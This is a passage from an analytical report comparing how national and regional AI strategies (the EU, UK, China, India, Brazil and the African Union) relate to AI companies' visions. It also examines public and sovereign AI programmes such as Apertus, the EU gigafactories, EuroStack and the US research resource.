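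Von der Leyen's argument also did not depend on the forecast. She wanted a more flexible budget because the EU allocates 90% of its money in advance, and AI was one of her examples of unpredictable change, alongside floods, heatwaves and the war in Ukraine. The record therefore links company leaders to a sentence by the head of the Commission, but not to the gigafactories, which the Commission had proposed before the speech.

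### What Europe wants AI for

Most of the Apply AI Strategy covers much more ordinary uses of AI. The Commission sets out plans for 11 areas, including healthcare, robotics, manufacturing, energy, farming and the public sector. It wants screening centres that use AI to detect cancer and heart disease earlier, self-driving vehicles in selected cities, and a model of the Earth system that would improve weather forecasts. For factories, it promotes "digital twins", virtual copies of a machine or production line that engineers can use to test changes before making them. It also sees a role for small specialised models alongside large general ones.

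The Commission is drawing about €1 billion from existing programmes, a modest sum for such a long list. Each area would get around €90 million if the Commission divided the money equally.

The slogan of the Commission's strategy is an "AI first policy", under which companies and public bodies would consider AI when they try to solve a problem. Shrishak and Birhane accuse the Commission of taking this from "Big Tech's playbook" and imposing AI on people "regardless of merit". The second charge goes too far, because the strategy encourages organisations to use AI while weighing its benefits and risks, but doesn't require them to adopt it. Still, the policy makes AI the default answer, and a hospital manager may find it awkward to explain why she chose something else. The American plan's "try-first" culture has a similar effect.

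The Commission's strategy also encourages organisations to build on European products where they can. Public bodies are supposed to buy European open-source AI, partly to help start-ups grow. If they did, an American company could lose customers because of a policy that supposedly repeats its vision.

The Commission measures progress by the share of businesses that use AI, and in both strategies it cites the 2024 figure of only 13.5%. The companies similarly cite their number of users, but the Commission counts firms, and a firm that uses one translation tool probably counts the same as one that has rebuilt its production line. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone is better off.

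The European Commission is more sympathetic than Amodei to people who choose not to use AI. It writes that farmers hesitate because they lack time and skills, distrust AI, do not know who would be liable for mistakes, and fear losing control over their decisions. These are sensible reasons, but the Commission's remedy is a platform to increase farmers' trust and help them find applications, which may do little to settle who is liable.

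Neither Britain nor the EU promises each citizen a personal assistant. Clifford expects people to benefit through better schools and healthcare, easier dealings with the state, and economic growth. The AI assistants he describes are mostly for employees, such as teachers planning lessons. The Commission comes closest to the empowerment frame when it writes that AI tools can "empower citizens and businesses" to manage their energy use.

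The table compares the strategies with the seven company claims.

| Company claim | British plan | EU strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will arrive | Likely, but uncertain | Treated as the direction of progress, with AGI as its destination |
| It will arrive soon | Agents "very soon", and a dominant role by 2029 if the trend holds | A leap with the next generation of models, but no date for AGI |
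| It will take this form | Mainly large models and datacentres | Large models and datacentres, but also robots, digital twins and small models |
| Rivals will build it if we do not | Yes, so Britain needs national champions | Yes, but Europe can still catch up |
| Everyone gets a personal assistant | No, assistants are mainly for staff | No, tools are mainly for firms and public bodies |
| Access equals benefit | No, people benefit through growth and public services | Partly, since the share of firms using AI is a measure of progress |
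| The user decides | No, those who build and govern AI have the most influence | Only within EU rules such as the AI Act |

On the last claim, Clifford takes nearly the opposite position to the companies. He writes that the people and countries who decide how AI systems operate, and what values they reflect, "will have huge influence over our lives". That is a reason to want a say in how companies build AI, but he does not suggest that individuals will gain that say by using it.

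Trust matters more in the EU's strategies than in the British plan. The Commission presents the AI Act as an advantage because companies can follow one set of rules across the whole market. It also says people will use AI more if they trust it. But it promises to make compliance easier too. Open Future's *AI Continent Action Plan* describes the April strategy as a shift towards industrial competitiveness alongside regulation.

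### Weak growth and foreign suppliers

The British and EU governments had their own reasons for wanting AI, independent of any company's vision. Labour had already promised better public services and the highest sustained growth in the G7, a group of large rich democracies. Clifford calls Britain "a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation" and finds it hard to see how the government could meet its growth target without AI. Almost any government in that position would have been drawn to a technology that might raise productivity without much public spending.

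The EU had similar problems. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote a report on its competitiveness in 2024. A year later, he said that Europe's growth model had long been under strain and that dependencies threatened its resilience, according to a European Commission transcript. He added that without faster growth, Europe could not pay for its climate, digital and security ambitions or for its ageing societies. The Apply AI Strategy follows his report in concentrating on industries where Europe is already strong.

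Dependence on foreign suppliers was a practical problem too. In April 2025 the Commission warned that Europe relied heavily on cloud infrastructure outside Europe. The Commission itself paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, according to Shrishak and Birhane. Its generative AI project, GPT@EC, relies on those contracts.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. Days later, von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives, including Amodei, that "the US and EU need to be strong partners in AI", according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026). She was asking for continued access to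 American models when Europe's dependence was most obvious. By August she was urging European businesses to make great strides in AI. She said that Europe had lost its cheap energy imports, open world trade, widening access to China's market and the strategic protection of the United States, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026).

These reasons explain why the governments wanted growth and independence, but not why officials expected AI to deliver them on such a scale. Industry may have had more influence on that expectation. Clifford's £400 billion came from a report on Google's impact, and three of the four people the Commission named as sources for its forecast ran AI or chip companies. The most plausible account is that the governments had their own reasons for pursuing these goals but got much of their confidence in AI from industry.

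The industry that the Commission consulted was often European. Before publishing the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission held 17 structured dialogues with representatives of particular sectors and a public consultation. Its later Expert Forum on Frontier AI included European AI developers, industry and investors alongside academics and officials. According to the Commission, these experts warned that the next one to two years "could be decisive". They recommended more computing power and energy, easier access to capital, and greater legal certainty about using copyrighted and personal data for training, all of which would benefit European developers. The forum's report does not represent the Commission's official position.

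In 2026 the Commission also appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. In June, campaign groups asked von der Leyen to revoke the appointment over what they called a clear risk of conflict of interest (The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026)). The Commission did not reply, and in September the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked it to respond, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). Snabe's appointment came too late to explain the 2025 strategies, but a manufacturer like Siemens has an obvious interest in the factories, robots and digital twins that fill the Apply AI Strategy, and much less interest in personal superintelligence for everyone.

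## Do strategies in China, India, Brazil and Africa follow a different vision?

China's central government published its "AI+" policy in August 2025, about five weeks after the White House released its AI Action Plan. The Indian government followed with governance guidelines in November. Brazil's national AI plan and the African Union's continental strategy both date from July 2024, two months before Altman published *The Intelligence Age*. Neither plan could have drawn on that essay or on Amodei's, though both could have drawn similar ideas from the companies' earlier statements.

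Officials in all four places take it for granted that AI will spread, but none of them makes AGI the reason for the policy.

| | Is AI's arrival treated as settled? | Who is to be empowered? | What role do companies have? | Does AGI appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 | The national economy, with firms, public services and households as users | They develop and adopt AI within priorities that the state sets | Briefly, as something to explore |
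| India | Yes, but officials treat forecasts of AI that outperforms people as only a possibility | Citizens, through public services, and start-ups | They get subsidised computing and follow mostly voluntary rules | Not in the principles or main recommendations |
| Brazil | Largely, and Brazil should build some of it | Citizens, through public services, and Brazilian firms | They receive most of the funding | Not as a goal |
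| African Union | Largely, as an opportunity that Africa could miss | African states and communities | They invest and act as partners, including foreign companies | Not as a goal |

### China's adoption targets

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents in China: above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It does not explain what these are percentages of. AI-enabled phones and computers count as smart devices, so China could get much of the way to 90% just because people replace their old phones. Even so, the targets are closer to the companies' user counts than anything in the US Action Plan is.

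The State Council is also more willing than the American, British or EU authorities to offer people AI assistants. It wants to explore "high-quality health assistants accessible to all", as well as AI study partners, virtual teachers and applications for companionship. These resemble the "super assistant" in the Tsinghua report of 2018. But unlike the companies, the Chinese government does not suggest that users will decide how to use AI. The same policy promotes AI for public security warnings and for policing the internet.

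Much of the language predates chatbots. The council uses Marxist terms, hoping for "revolutionary leaps" in the productive forces and changes in the relations of production. It also wants AI to help China basically achieve socialist modernisation by 2035, a date the Communist Party set in 2017. The name resembles "Internet+", a government programme from 2015.

China's *15th Five Year Plan*, for 2026 to 2030, repeats the AI+ programme and includes a nationwide computing network. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum of China specialists, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), that the network would pool computing power and send work to underused datacentres. She thinks US export controls on advanced chips pushed China to use its existing hardware more efficiently. She cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28% in China and 60% in the United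 States, and attributes the gap to state firms and agencies that run their own small datacentres.

Officials have also set targets for particular industries. In the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, which CSET translated, they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models and plan to select 1,000 companies as benchmarks. The Chinese vision therefore includes large general models, but officials want them mainly for use in factories.

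Companies have good reasons to go along with this. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Some datacentres that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. The developer Zhipu AI adapted its models to Chinese chips before the government had finished the five-year plan, because public contracts practically required it. Companies may also start to influence the government in turn, since it now wants them to take a larger part in decisions about national technology projects.

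China's five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous one, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute. AGI gets much less attention. The government says it will explore "pathways towards general AI", and the writer Johanna Costigan points out that the Chinese term is closer in meaning to a system with many uses than to one that thinks like a person. The government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. Costigan concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but doesn't want to stake the country's future on it.

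That seems right, although she may slightly understate the interest. The *15th Five Year Plan* also lists "a brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its brain science projects, which sounds closer to the human-like AI that American companies describe.

### India's public infrastructure

Indian government documents differ in how certain they sound about AI. The government's Press Information Bureau (2026) calls it "the defining force of the Fifth Industrial Revolution". The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) are more careful, saying that "some experts speculate" that AI will outperform people in communication, scientific research and creative work within a decade. They then raise the question of what that would mean for governance if it is a real possibility. This wording leaves room to doubt the forecast and presents it as a reason to plan rather than to race.

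In his preface to the guidelines, the government's chief scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, wants AI's benefits to reach "the last citizen" through better diagnosis in rural clinics, teaching in local languages and help for farmers in dealing with the climate. The committee wants to build these services on India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems it already uses for identity (Aadhaar), payments (UPI) and official documents (DigiLocker). A villager could then use AI through a public service, perhaps by speaking in her own language, without subscribing to a chatbot.

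The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, pays for much of this. By August 2025 it was offering researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, at subsidised rates. A platform called AIKosh held 1,500 datasets and 217 models. Each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have more than twice as many processors as the whole Indian scheme.

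A year later, the government had approved about 9.3 million subsidised GPU hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 hours per project, or 100 GPUs running for a little over two weeks. This is useful for adapting a model to an Indian language but far too little to compete with OpenAI. The government had also selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, the general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Eight of these were for small language models.

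The Indian state takes shares in some of the companies it helps. In the first phase, it offered start-ups support worth up to 25% of their computing costs, with 40% of that support as grants and 60% in return for equity. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a planned 1-2% stake in Sarvam, a developer that investors valued at $1.5 billion. The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million and would give taxpayers a share of any profits but little control.

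The guidelines contain a lot that companies would like. One of the seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee sees no need for a separate AI law at present, prefers voluntary measures, and favours allowing text and data mining with protections for copyright holders. However, the documented source of all seven principles is a financial regulator, since the committee openly adapted them from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Industry could still have influenced that report.

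The Press Information Bureau (2025) says that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", which makes them sound stricter than they are. Sector regulators would have to use existing laws to stop a dangerous system, and they could have done that without the guidelines.

### The New Delhi summit

At an international AI summit hosted by India in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for AI to become "a tool for inclusion and empowerment, particularly for the Global South", according to PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He also made national sovereignty part of his vision for AI. The companies' essays describe individuals gaining power by using AI, whereas Modi was talking at least as much about poorer countries gaining power relative to richer ones.

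The summit's declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) is less ambitious. The participants call AI an "inflection point" and write that today's choices will shape "the AI-enabled world" that future generations inherit. They assume an AI-enabled world is coming but leave its shape open. They do not mention AGI, but they hope AI will help individuals gain knowledge and services, which is fairly close to the empowerment frame.

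The United States, China, the EU, Brazil and 12 African countries are among the 92 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, but Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union are not. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in its roughly two pages, which probably helps explain why so many governments agreed to it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people had hoped the summit would help stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits. The summit produced large investments but few binding commitments.

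### Brazil and the African Union

The Brazilian government's plan, *IA para o Bem de Todos* ("AI for the Good of All"), covers 2024 to 2028 and has a budget of about 23 billion reais, roughly $4 billion. Its vision is clearest in the proposed Portuguese language models, which would be trained on Brazilian data that reflect the country's culture and regional differences. The government also wants one of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

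The budget suggests somewhat different priorities from the title. The government assigned about 13.8 billion reais, or 60% of the total, to innovation in business, much of it as loans. It assigned about 1.8 billion, or 8%, to improving public services. The government is relying on Brazilian firms to pass the benefits on to everyone, which may well happen eventually. This approach is much closer to earlier Brazilian industrial policy, in which public lenders supported national companies, than to Zuckerberg's vision of personal superintelligence.

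The African Union's strategy focuses even less on individual users. It presents AI as a way to achieve Agenda 2063, a development programme that African leaders adopted in 2015, and concentrates on fields such as farming, health and education. The African Union wants member states to write their own strategies and develop datasets in African languages. These datasets matter because even a cheap model is of little use to a farmer who speaks only Hausa or Amharic if it works badly in that language.

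The African Union can't make its members carry out the strategy, and it can't fund computing on a scale close to India's or Brazil's. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* warned that African strategies often include commitments that governments can't soon meet. The continental strategy is therefore good evidence of what African officials want, but it does little to show that a distinct African vision has become embedded.

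### Disagreements within countries

A strategy can make a country look more united than it is. In 2025 Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng published a study based on 40 interviews, 18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China. They asked people from industry, universities, the media and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) how they saw AI's future, who promoted each vision and what it was supposed to achieve.

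The study found three main imaginaries in each country. In the United States, government and industry promoted a race for global dominance. Industry also presented AI as the key technology of the future, with Silicon Valley companies at the centre of regulation. Academics, journalists, NGOs and some researchers inside the companies preferred to see AI as a tool that people control. One compared it to a hammer, which does nothing by itself. Some employees of AI companies described their work more modestly in private than their employers did in public.

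In Germany, some people wanted the country to stay in the AI race through good regulation, while others thought European rules were too general and cooperation across borders mattered more. A third group, led by academics, also saw AI as a tool under human control.

The Chinese interviewees were more critical than an official plan would suggest. Many expected AI to help with inequality, crime and an ageing population, but they also described China as a stumbling superpower, held back by its dependence on foreign chips and by investors who wanted quick profits. One complained that companies chased whatever the government or investors favoured: "Last year, it was the metaverse; this year, it's LLMs." Several admired OpenAI, and some called Europe's data protection law a "perfect protocol".

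Richter and her co-authors conclude that people within each country dispute its national vision, and that the one idea all three countries share is an AI race, along with the fear of falling behind. The first conclusion is well supported, because even a small sample can show that people disagree. The interviews are less useful for judging how common each view is. Seven of the ten people interviewed in China were academics, and none came from the media or an NGO. The interview breakdown has no category for government, so much of what the study says about officials comes from people who deal with them.

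Some of the Chinese pessimism is also out of date. Interviewees said China had nothing to match ChatGPT, but DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have since released strong models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence in the new five-year plan, whereas policymakers five years earlier had worried about falling too far behind the United States.

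### Can shared stories cause conflict?

Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, put more weight on the differences between countries. They reviewed AI policy in the United States, China and the EU and examined conflicts between pairs of them. They argue that each government relies on a story, rooted in history, about who its people are and what the state should do about technology. These stories lead to different ideas of AI's benefits and harms, and so to policies that clash. Yang and colleagues argue that these clashes leave international rules too weak for the problems AI creates.

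That account fits the dispute over the state's role. American officials mainly want to remove obstacles for companies, while Chinese officials want to organise chips, data and computing themselves. But Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the two governments' plans. Both governments present AI as crucial to strategic competition, want faster development and adoption, and support open models despite the risks.

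The two governments may therefore clash partly because their narratives are so alike. If each believes that AI is a race it must win, they will clash however well they understand each other's history. Yang and colleagues would ideally like policymakers to get better at interpreting other countries' narratives, which could prevent misunderstandings but would not help much with a real conflict of interest. Their more practical proposal is to look for narrow technical areas where countries need the same thing, which could work whether or not their narratives differ.

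### Silicon Valley or older national projects?

Two opposed explanations for these strategies are that visions of AI spread from Silicon Valley to the rest of the world, and that each state adapts AI to a project it already had. Dates offer a rough test, because a purpose a government adopted before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is unlikely to come from the current AI boom.

Nearly all the purposes in these strategies are older. Chinese officials link AI to goals for 2035, and African officials link it to goals for 2063. Indian officials link it to the government's goal of making India a developed country by 2047, the centenary of independence. India's first AI strategy already used the slogan "AI for all". In early 2022, China began its national programme to move computing work to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap.

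The Chinese, Indian and Brazilian governments now all want their own large models and the computing power to train them, which early national strategies rarely discussed. This matches the companies' claim that AI will take the form of large models, although the success of ChatGPT may have been enough to persuade the governments. Indian and Chinese officials have also adapted the idea. The Indian committee encourages small, "lightweight" models that use fewer resources, and Chinese officials want specialised models for every industry.

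Chinese companies provide a better test, because some of them talk about AGI much as American companies do. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said he wants to create it. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a certainty and only a step towards superintelligence. Chinese executives either took the idea that AGI is inevitable from American companies or developed it themselves. Yet their government, which works closely with these companies, gave general AI one clause in the main AI chapters of its five-year plan. Costigan thinks officials set the terms of the AI debate in China, while people in the United States mostly react to what the laboratories say.

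The Chinese case suggests that a company's vision does not naturally become the state's. But China has its own leading AI companies and a government that can tell them what to prioritise, so smaller or poorer countries may not be able to resist as easily.

In India and Africa, foreign companies can also reach people without going through a national strategy. In late 2025, OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, and Google offered customers of the mobile network Jio 18 free months of its paid Gemini service. These offers put the empowerment frame into practice without any promise from the Indian government. India's subsidised computing also depends heavily on chips from American companies such as Nvidia.

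Governments sometimes choose to work with foreign AI companies. In November 2025, the Rwandan government and ALX, an African training company, agreed with Anthropic to provide a learning assistant that runs on Claude. Rwanda could give learners a capable assistant much sooner this way than by waiting for an African model, but the arrangement makes it dependent on a foreign supplier. The US order of June 2026 against foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models presumably covered Indians and Rwandans as well as Europeans.

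## Have public and sovereign AI programmes put a different vision into practice?

Soon after studying the first national AI strategies with Bareis, Katzenbach told an interviewer that he missed ideas of AI as a public good and, even more, "scenarios that do without AI" (HIIG, *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI*, 2019). Macron had already used the phrase "public good", but Katzenbach thought most concrete scenarios were about what was possible, convenient or efficient.

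Since then, governments have funded programmes that are supposed to offer an alternative to AI from a few large companies. They describe these programmes as "public AI", "sovereign AI" or both, although the two terms imply different goals.

### Two kinds of alternative

Public AI is publicly funded, openly accessible and accountable to the public, so it changes who owns the technology and who is accountable for it. Sovereign AI is AI capacity, such as computing centres, models or data, that a state controls or claims to control. It may change only where the technology is located and whose laws apply. A datacentre in Poland that a Polish company runs for profit could be sovereign without being public.

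The case for public AI is that it could give people a say over AI, which access to a company's assistant does not. A hospital could find out what an open public model was trained on, adapt the model, and keep a copy that nobody could withdraw. Public money could also pay for things that companies have little reason to provide, such as good performance in Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers. The main weakness of public AI is capability, because public institutions spend far less than the frontier companies. Patients and pupils could end up with a worse tool.

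The case for sovereign AI is mostly about securing supply. A European company with its own model would be much less exposed to an order like the US order of June 2026 against foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Even a weaker domestic model could help a government bargain with foreign suppliers by giving it a fallback.

But citizens can be as powerless against a national company as against a foreign one. Tran's *Who Can Change Course* cites Mügge's finding that the EU debate has generally put legal independence and competitiveness ahead of control by citizens.

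The table compares four programmes. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip.

| | Apertus | EU AI gigafactories | EuroStack | US National AI Research Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Open Swiss language models | Up to seven very large computing centres | European technology from chips to software | Computing, data and models for researchers |
| Money | Over 10 million GPU hours, plus university funding | About €30 billion planned, including €1 billion of firm EU money | €300 billion proposed over ten years | $2.6 billion proposed over six years |
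| Legal basis | No special law | Regulation 2026/150 | None | A 2021 law set up only the task force that designed it |
| Operator | Two federal universities and a national supercomputing centre | Consortia led by industry | None | National Science Foundation |
| Suppliers | Nvidia for chips | Chipmakers from Europe or "likeminded countries" | European companies where possible | Federal agencies and technology companies |
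| Users | Anyone | Companies, researchers and public bodies | European governments and companies | Researchers and students |
| Results | Two main releases and several applications | No site selected yet | A proposal that the EU has not adopted as a programme | Over 400 research teams by August 2025 |

### Apertus, layer by layer

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. CSCS (2026) calls it one of the world's largest fully open language models, meaning outsiders can download it and examine its training data, code and development process. According to Swisscom (2025), CSCS devoted more than 10 million GPU hours to Apertus and to research on models for particular fields. That is slightly more than India had approved for all 237 of its subsidised projects.

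Public control is weakest at the bottom layer, the chips. The developers trained Apertus on the Alps supercomputer, which uses Nvidia processors. If the United States restricted exports, CSCS could keep using the chips it has but would struggle to replace or add to them.

Public control is strongest in the data centre. The Alps supercomputer is in Lugano and belongs to a public institution, so public bodies decide who may use it and for what. These bodies answer to taxpayers only indirectly, through the federal government and the board that oversees the universities, and Swiss citizens have never voted on what Apertus should be for.

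The developers have deliberately given up some control over the model itself. They released Apertus under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change it or sell products based on it. No company or government, including Switzerland's, could recall the copies that people have downloaded. The universities still decide what goes into the next version.

Most of the training data came from the public web, so the Swiss state does not own it. The developers honoured site owners' requests to keep automated collectors away, including requests made after the text was first collected. This gives the owners some say but does little for people whose writing appears on someone else's site. The data are documented, so critics can at least check what the developers used.

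Whoever builds an application on Apertus controls it. The canton of Ticino runs its own translation service on the model, so it can translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model on its own equipment to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts and compare politicians' statements with what they did later. EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one of the foundations for medical models. People without suitable computers of their own can use version 1.5 through a public service described in Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

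These uses put a different vision into practice, in which a local institution runs AI for its own work and can inspect it. They are modest, though, and the examples come from the developers, who do not say how many people use Apertus or how its translations compare with those of a commercial model. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That aim is sensible for a translation service, but it leaves Switzerland dependent on those companies for any task that needs the most capable AI.

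### Who will own the gigafactories?

The EU's AI gigafactories are far larger and less public. The AI Continent Action Plan proposed up to five, and the EU now wants up to seven. The EU and participating countries fund supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which can also support gigafactories under a change to EU law that took effect on 20 January 2026 (European Commission, *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026)). Ten member states, including France and Germany, backed the project but wanted several concerns resolved before the tender opened (Council of the EU (2026)).

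Consortia led by industry will build and run the centres. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the law let public authorities either help pay for the machines or promise to buy computing time, and that the tender uses the second option. The EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of the cost of a centre's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match them. If the states match the EU's purchases exactly, the public will buy time worth up to about a third of that cost. The operator can sell any computing time the public does not buy.

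A gigafactory's operator can sell computing capacity to American cloud companies. The tender allows "hyperscalers", the largest cloud providers, to act as anchor customers, and the services they offer from a gigafactory "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Bidders with a few large customers must plan to add more European customers over time. Open Future points out that the companies with enough demand to make the centres profitable will probably include those Europe wants to depend on less. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), written on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, shows that the industry was worried about this before the tender opened.

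Much of the money is also uncertain. The EU has committed €1 billion and plans to add €4 billion from its next long-term budget, which member states have not yet agreed. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the eventual size as at least 75,000 advanced processors each for four sites and at least 100,000 each for the other three. But the centres will grow in two phases, and in the first, the four smaller sites need only as many processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, according to a copy of the Commission's announcement published by CDE Almería. Without the second round of funding, the EU could end up with several more centres of roughly the size it already has.

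Nobody had submitted a bid by 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is weak evidence that companies were not interested, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days. More worryingly, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026) later moved the deadline for the four smaller sites to February 2027 because some governments still had to complete their budget procedures and commit their share. Bidding for the larger sites closed on 3 December. Selected centres will have up to 18 months from signing a contract to start operating, so the first may not open until the second half of 2028.

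European governments are also trying something that could be closer to public AI. On 2 December seven countries launched the European Future AI Lab, a non-profit research laboratory. It combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Whether it becomes public AI will depend on who governs it and whether outsiders can use and inspect its models, not on its non-profit status alone.

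### EuroStack and the American research resource

EuroStack is a more ambitious answer to Europe's dependence. Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone set it out in a 2025 report for the Bertelsmann Foundation. They want Europe to build up its own capacity in every layer of digital technology, from raw materials and chips to cloud services, software and AI. They estimate that this would cost about €300 billion over ten years, so an average year would cost as much as the entire planned gigafactory programme, €30 billion.

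EuroStack is attractive because it addresses chips, cloud and models together. A European model on an American cloud, or a European cloud full of American chips, still leaves a foreign supplier in a strong position. Its supporters include many European technology companies, which asked the Commission in March 2025 to make public bodies buy European products and would profit if it did. EuroStack could therefore replace one industry's vision with another's, unless the money came with conditions on openness or public ownership.

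The US National AI Research Resource has got further. It is meant to give researchers and students computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford. President Biden ordered a pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024. Companies supplied much of what it offers. Nvidia, for example, promised $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order but kept the pilot, and its 2025 Action Plan supports a lasting version.

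The proposed budget of $2.6 billion is about $430 million a year. Private investors put more than 600 times as much, $285.9 billion, into American AI in 2025, according to figures Tran takes from Stanford's AI Index. The resource widens access without changing who owns most of the technology, so it is fairly close to the companies' idea that access equals benefit. But its users are scientists, and some of them can use the computing power to test the companies' claims, which a free chatbot subscription would not let them do.

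### Does sovereign AI repeat the companies' vision?

Nvidia has perhaps done more than any other company to promote sovereign AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a government summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. In August 2025 the company said it expected more than $20 billion in revenue from sovereign AI that year. Its customers would be spending heavily with a foreign chip company to gain independence from foreign AI companies.

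The gigafactories fit this pattern. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for consortia. The same law excludes "high-risk vendors" from the supply chain, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026). EU officials have mostly used that term for Chinese companies such as Huawei. In practice, the programme protects Europe from some foreign suppliers much more than from others.

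Even the name of the Commission's "AI factories" computing programme may have come from Nvidia. Huang was using the phrase for datacentres by 2022, and the Commission adopted it in January 2024, though officials may have picked it up elsewhere. The Commission also uses it more broadly, to include training and support for start-ups.

States justify these programmes by citing the same race that the companies describe. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) presents the gigafactories as an attempt to close the gap with the United States and China. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates" (Quartz, 2026). In the week EFAI launched, eight European groups joined forces in Paris to "win the AI race", according to the headline of Euronews' *Eight European groups join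 forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026).

Nvidia's argument may be right even though the company stands to profit from it. The EU set up its supercomputing programme in 2018 partly to rely less on foreign machines, so its wish for independence did not come from Nvidia. The companies more plausibly influenced the form that the policy takes. Open Future argues that building very large centres before the demand exists steers European developers towards AI that needs such centres. If smaller models turn out to be enough for most hospitals and factories, Europe will have paid for the wrong kind of infrastructure.

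So the objection is largely right about the gigafactories, where a law and a budget now support the companies' claim about the form AI will take. It is much weaker against Apertus. Nvidia sold the chips for Alps, but the frontier companies are not offering a fully open model that a canton can run for itself.

### Who can change course?

Supporters of sovereign AI reasonably reply that partial control still gives a state more choices. A subscription to a foreign model can end overnight, but installed chips keep working after the supplier stops selling new ones, at least until they need repairs or new software. If an American company withdrew its translation service, Ticino could carry on with Apertus. Almost no country can achieve complete independence, so it is a poor standard for judging these programmes.

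Tran asks a more useful question, which is who can revise a decision to use AI, and divides it into two parts. "Authoritative corrigibility" means that a well-founded complaint can reach someone with the power to change what happens. "Retained option value" means that a workable alternative still exists after an institution has committed itself.

Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order staff to stop using a system, but the hospital cannot safely carry on without it. In the other, switching would be easy, but nobody has to consider complaints about the system. Owning a datacentre would not necessarily help either hospital. Tran also warns that a domestic supplier is not always easier to leave than a foreign one.

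By this standard, Apertus does well on alternatives, because users can adapt it, move it to other machines or replace it. It does less well on complaints, because a resident of Ticino who objects to a bad translation has to rely on the canton's ordinary procedures. In Tran's view, a list of other suppliers is weak evidence that an institution could switch, and a tested migration is much stronger evidence. Ticino could provide that evidence by running its translation service on a different model for a week.

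The gigafactories are harder to judge because none exists yet. Once public authorities have signed contracts to buy computing time, they will have to pay even if their needs change. However, most of the EU's money depends on a later budget, which makes investors nervous but gives governments a chance to reconsider after the first phase.

Tran's standard is still mostly a set of questions. His review draws on 72 references that he selected for relevance, without keeping a full record of the search. He found no comparable records from the United States, China or France that followed a complaint through to a correction. Governments publish how many chips they have bought and how much they have spent, but they would also need to publish which systems they changed or stopped using after someone objected.

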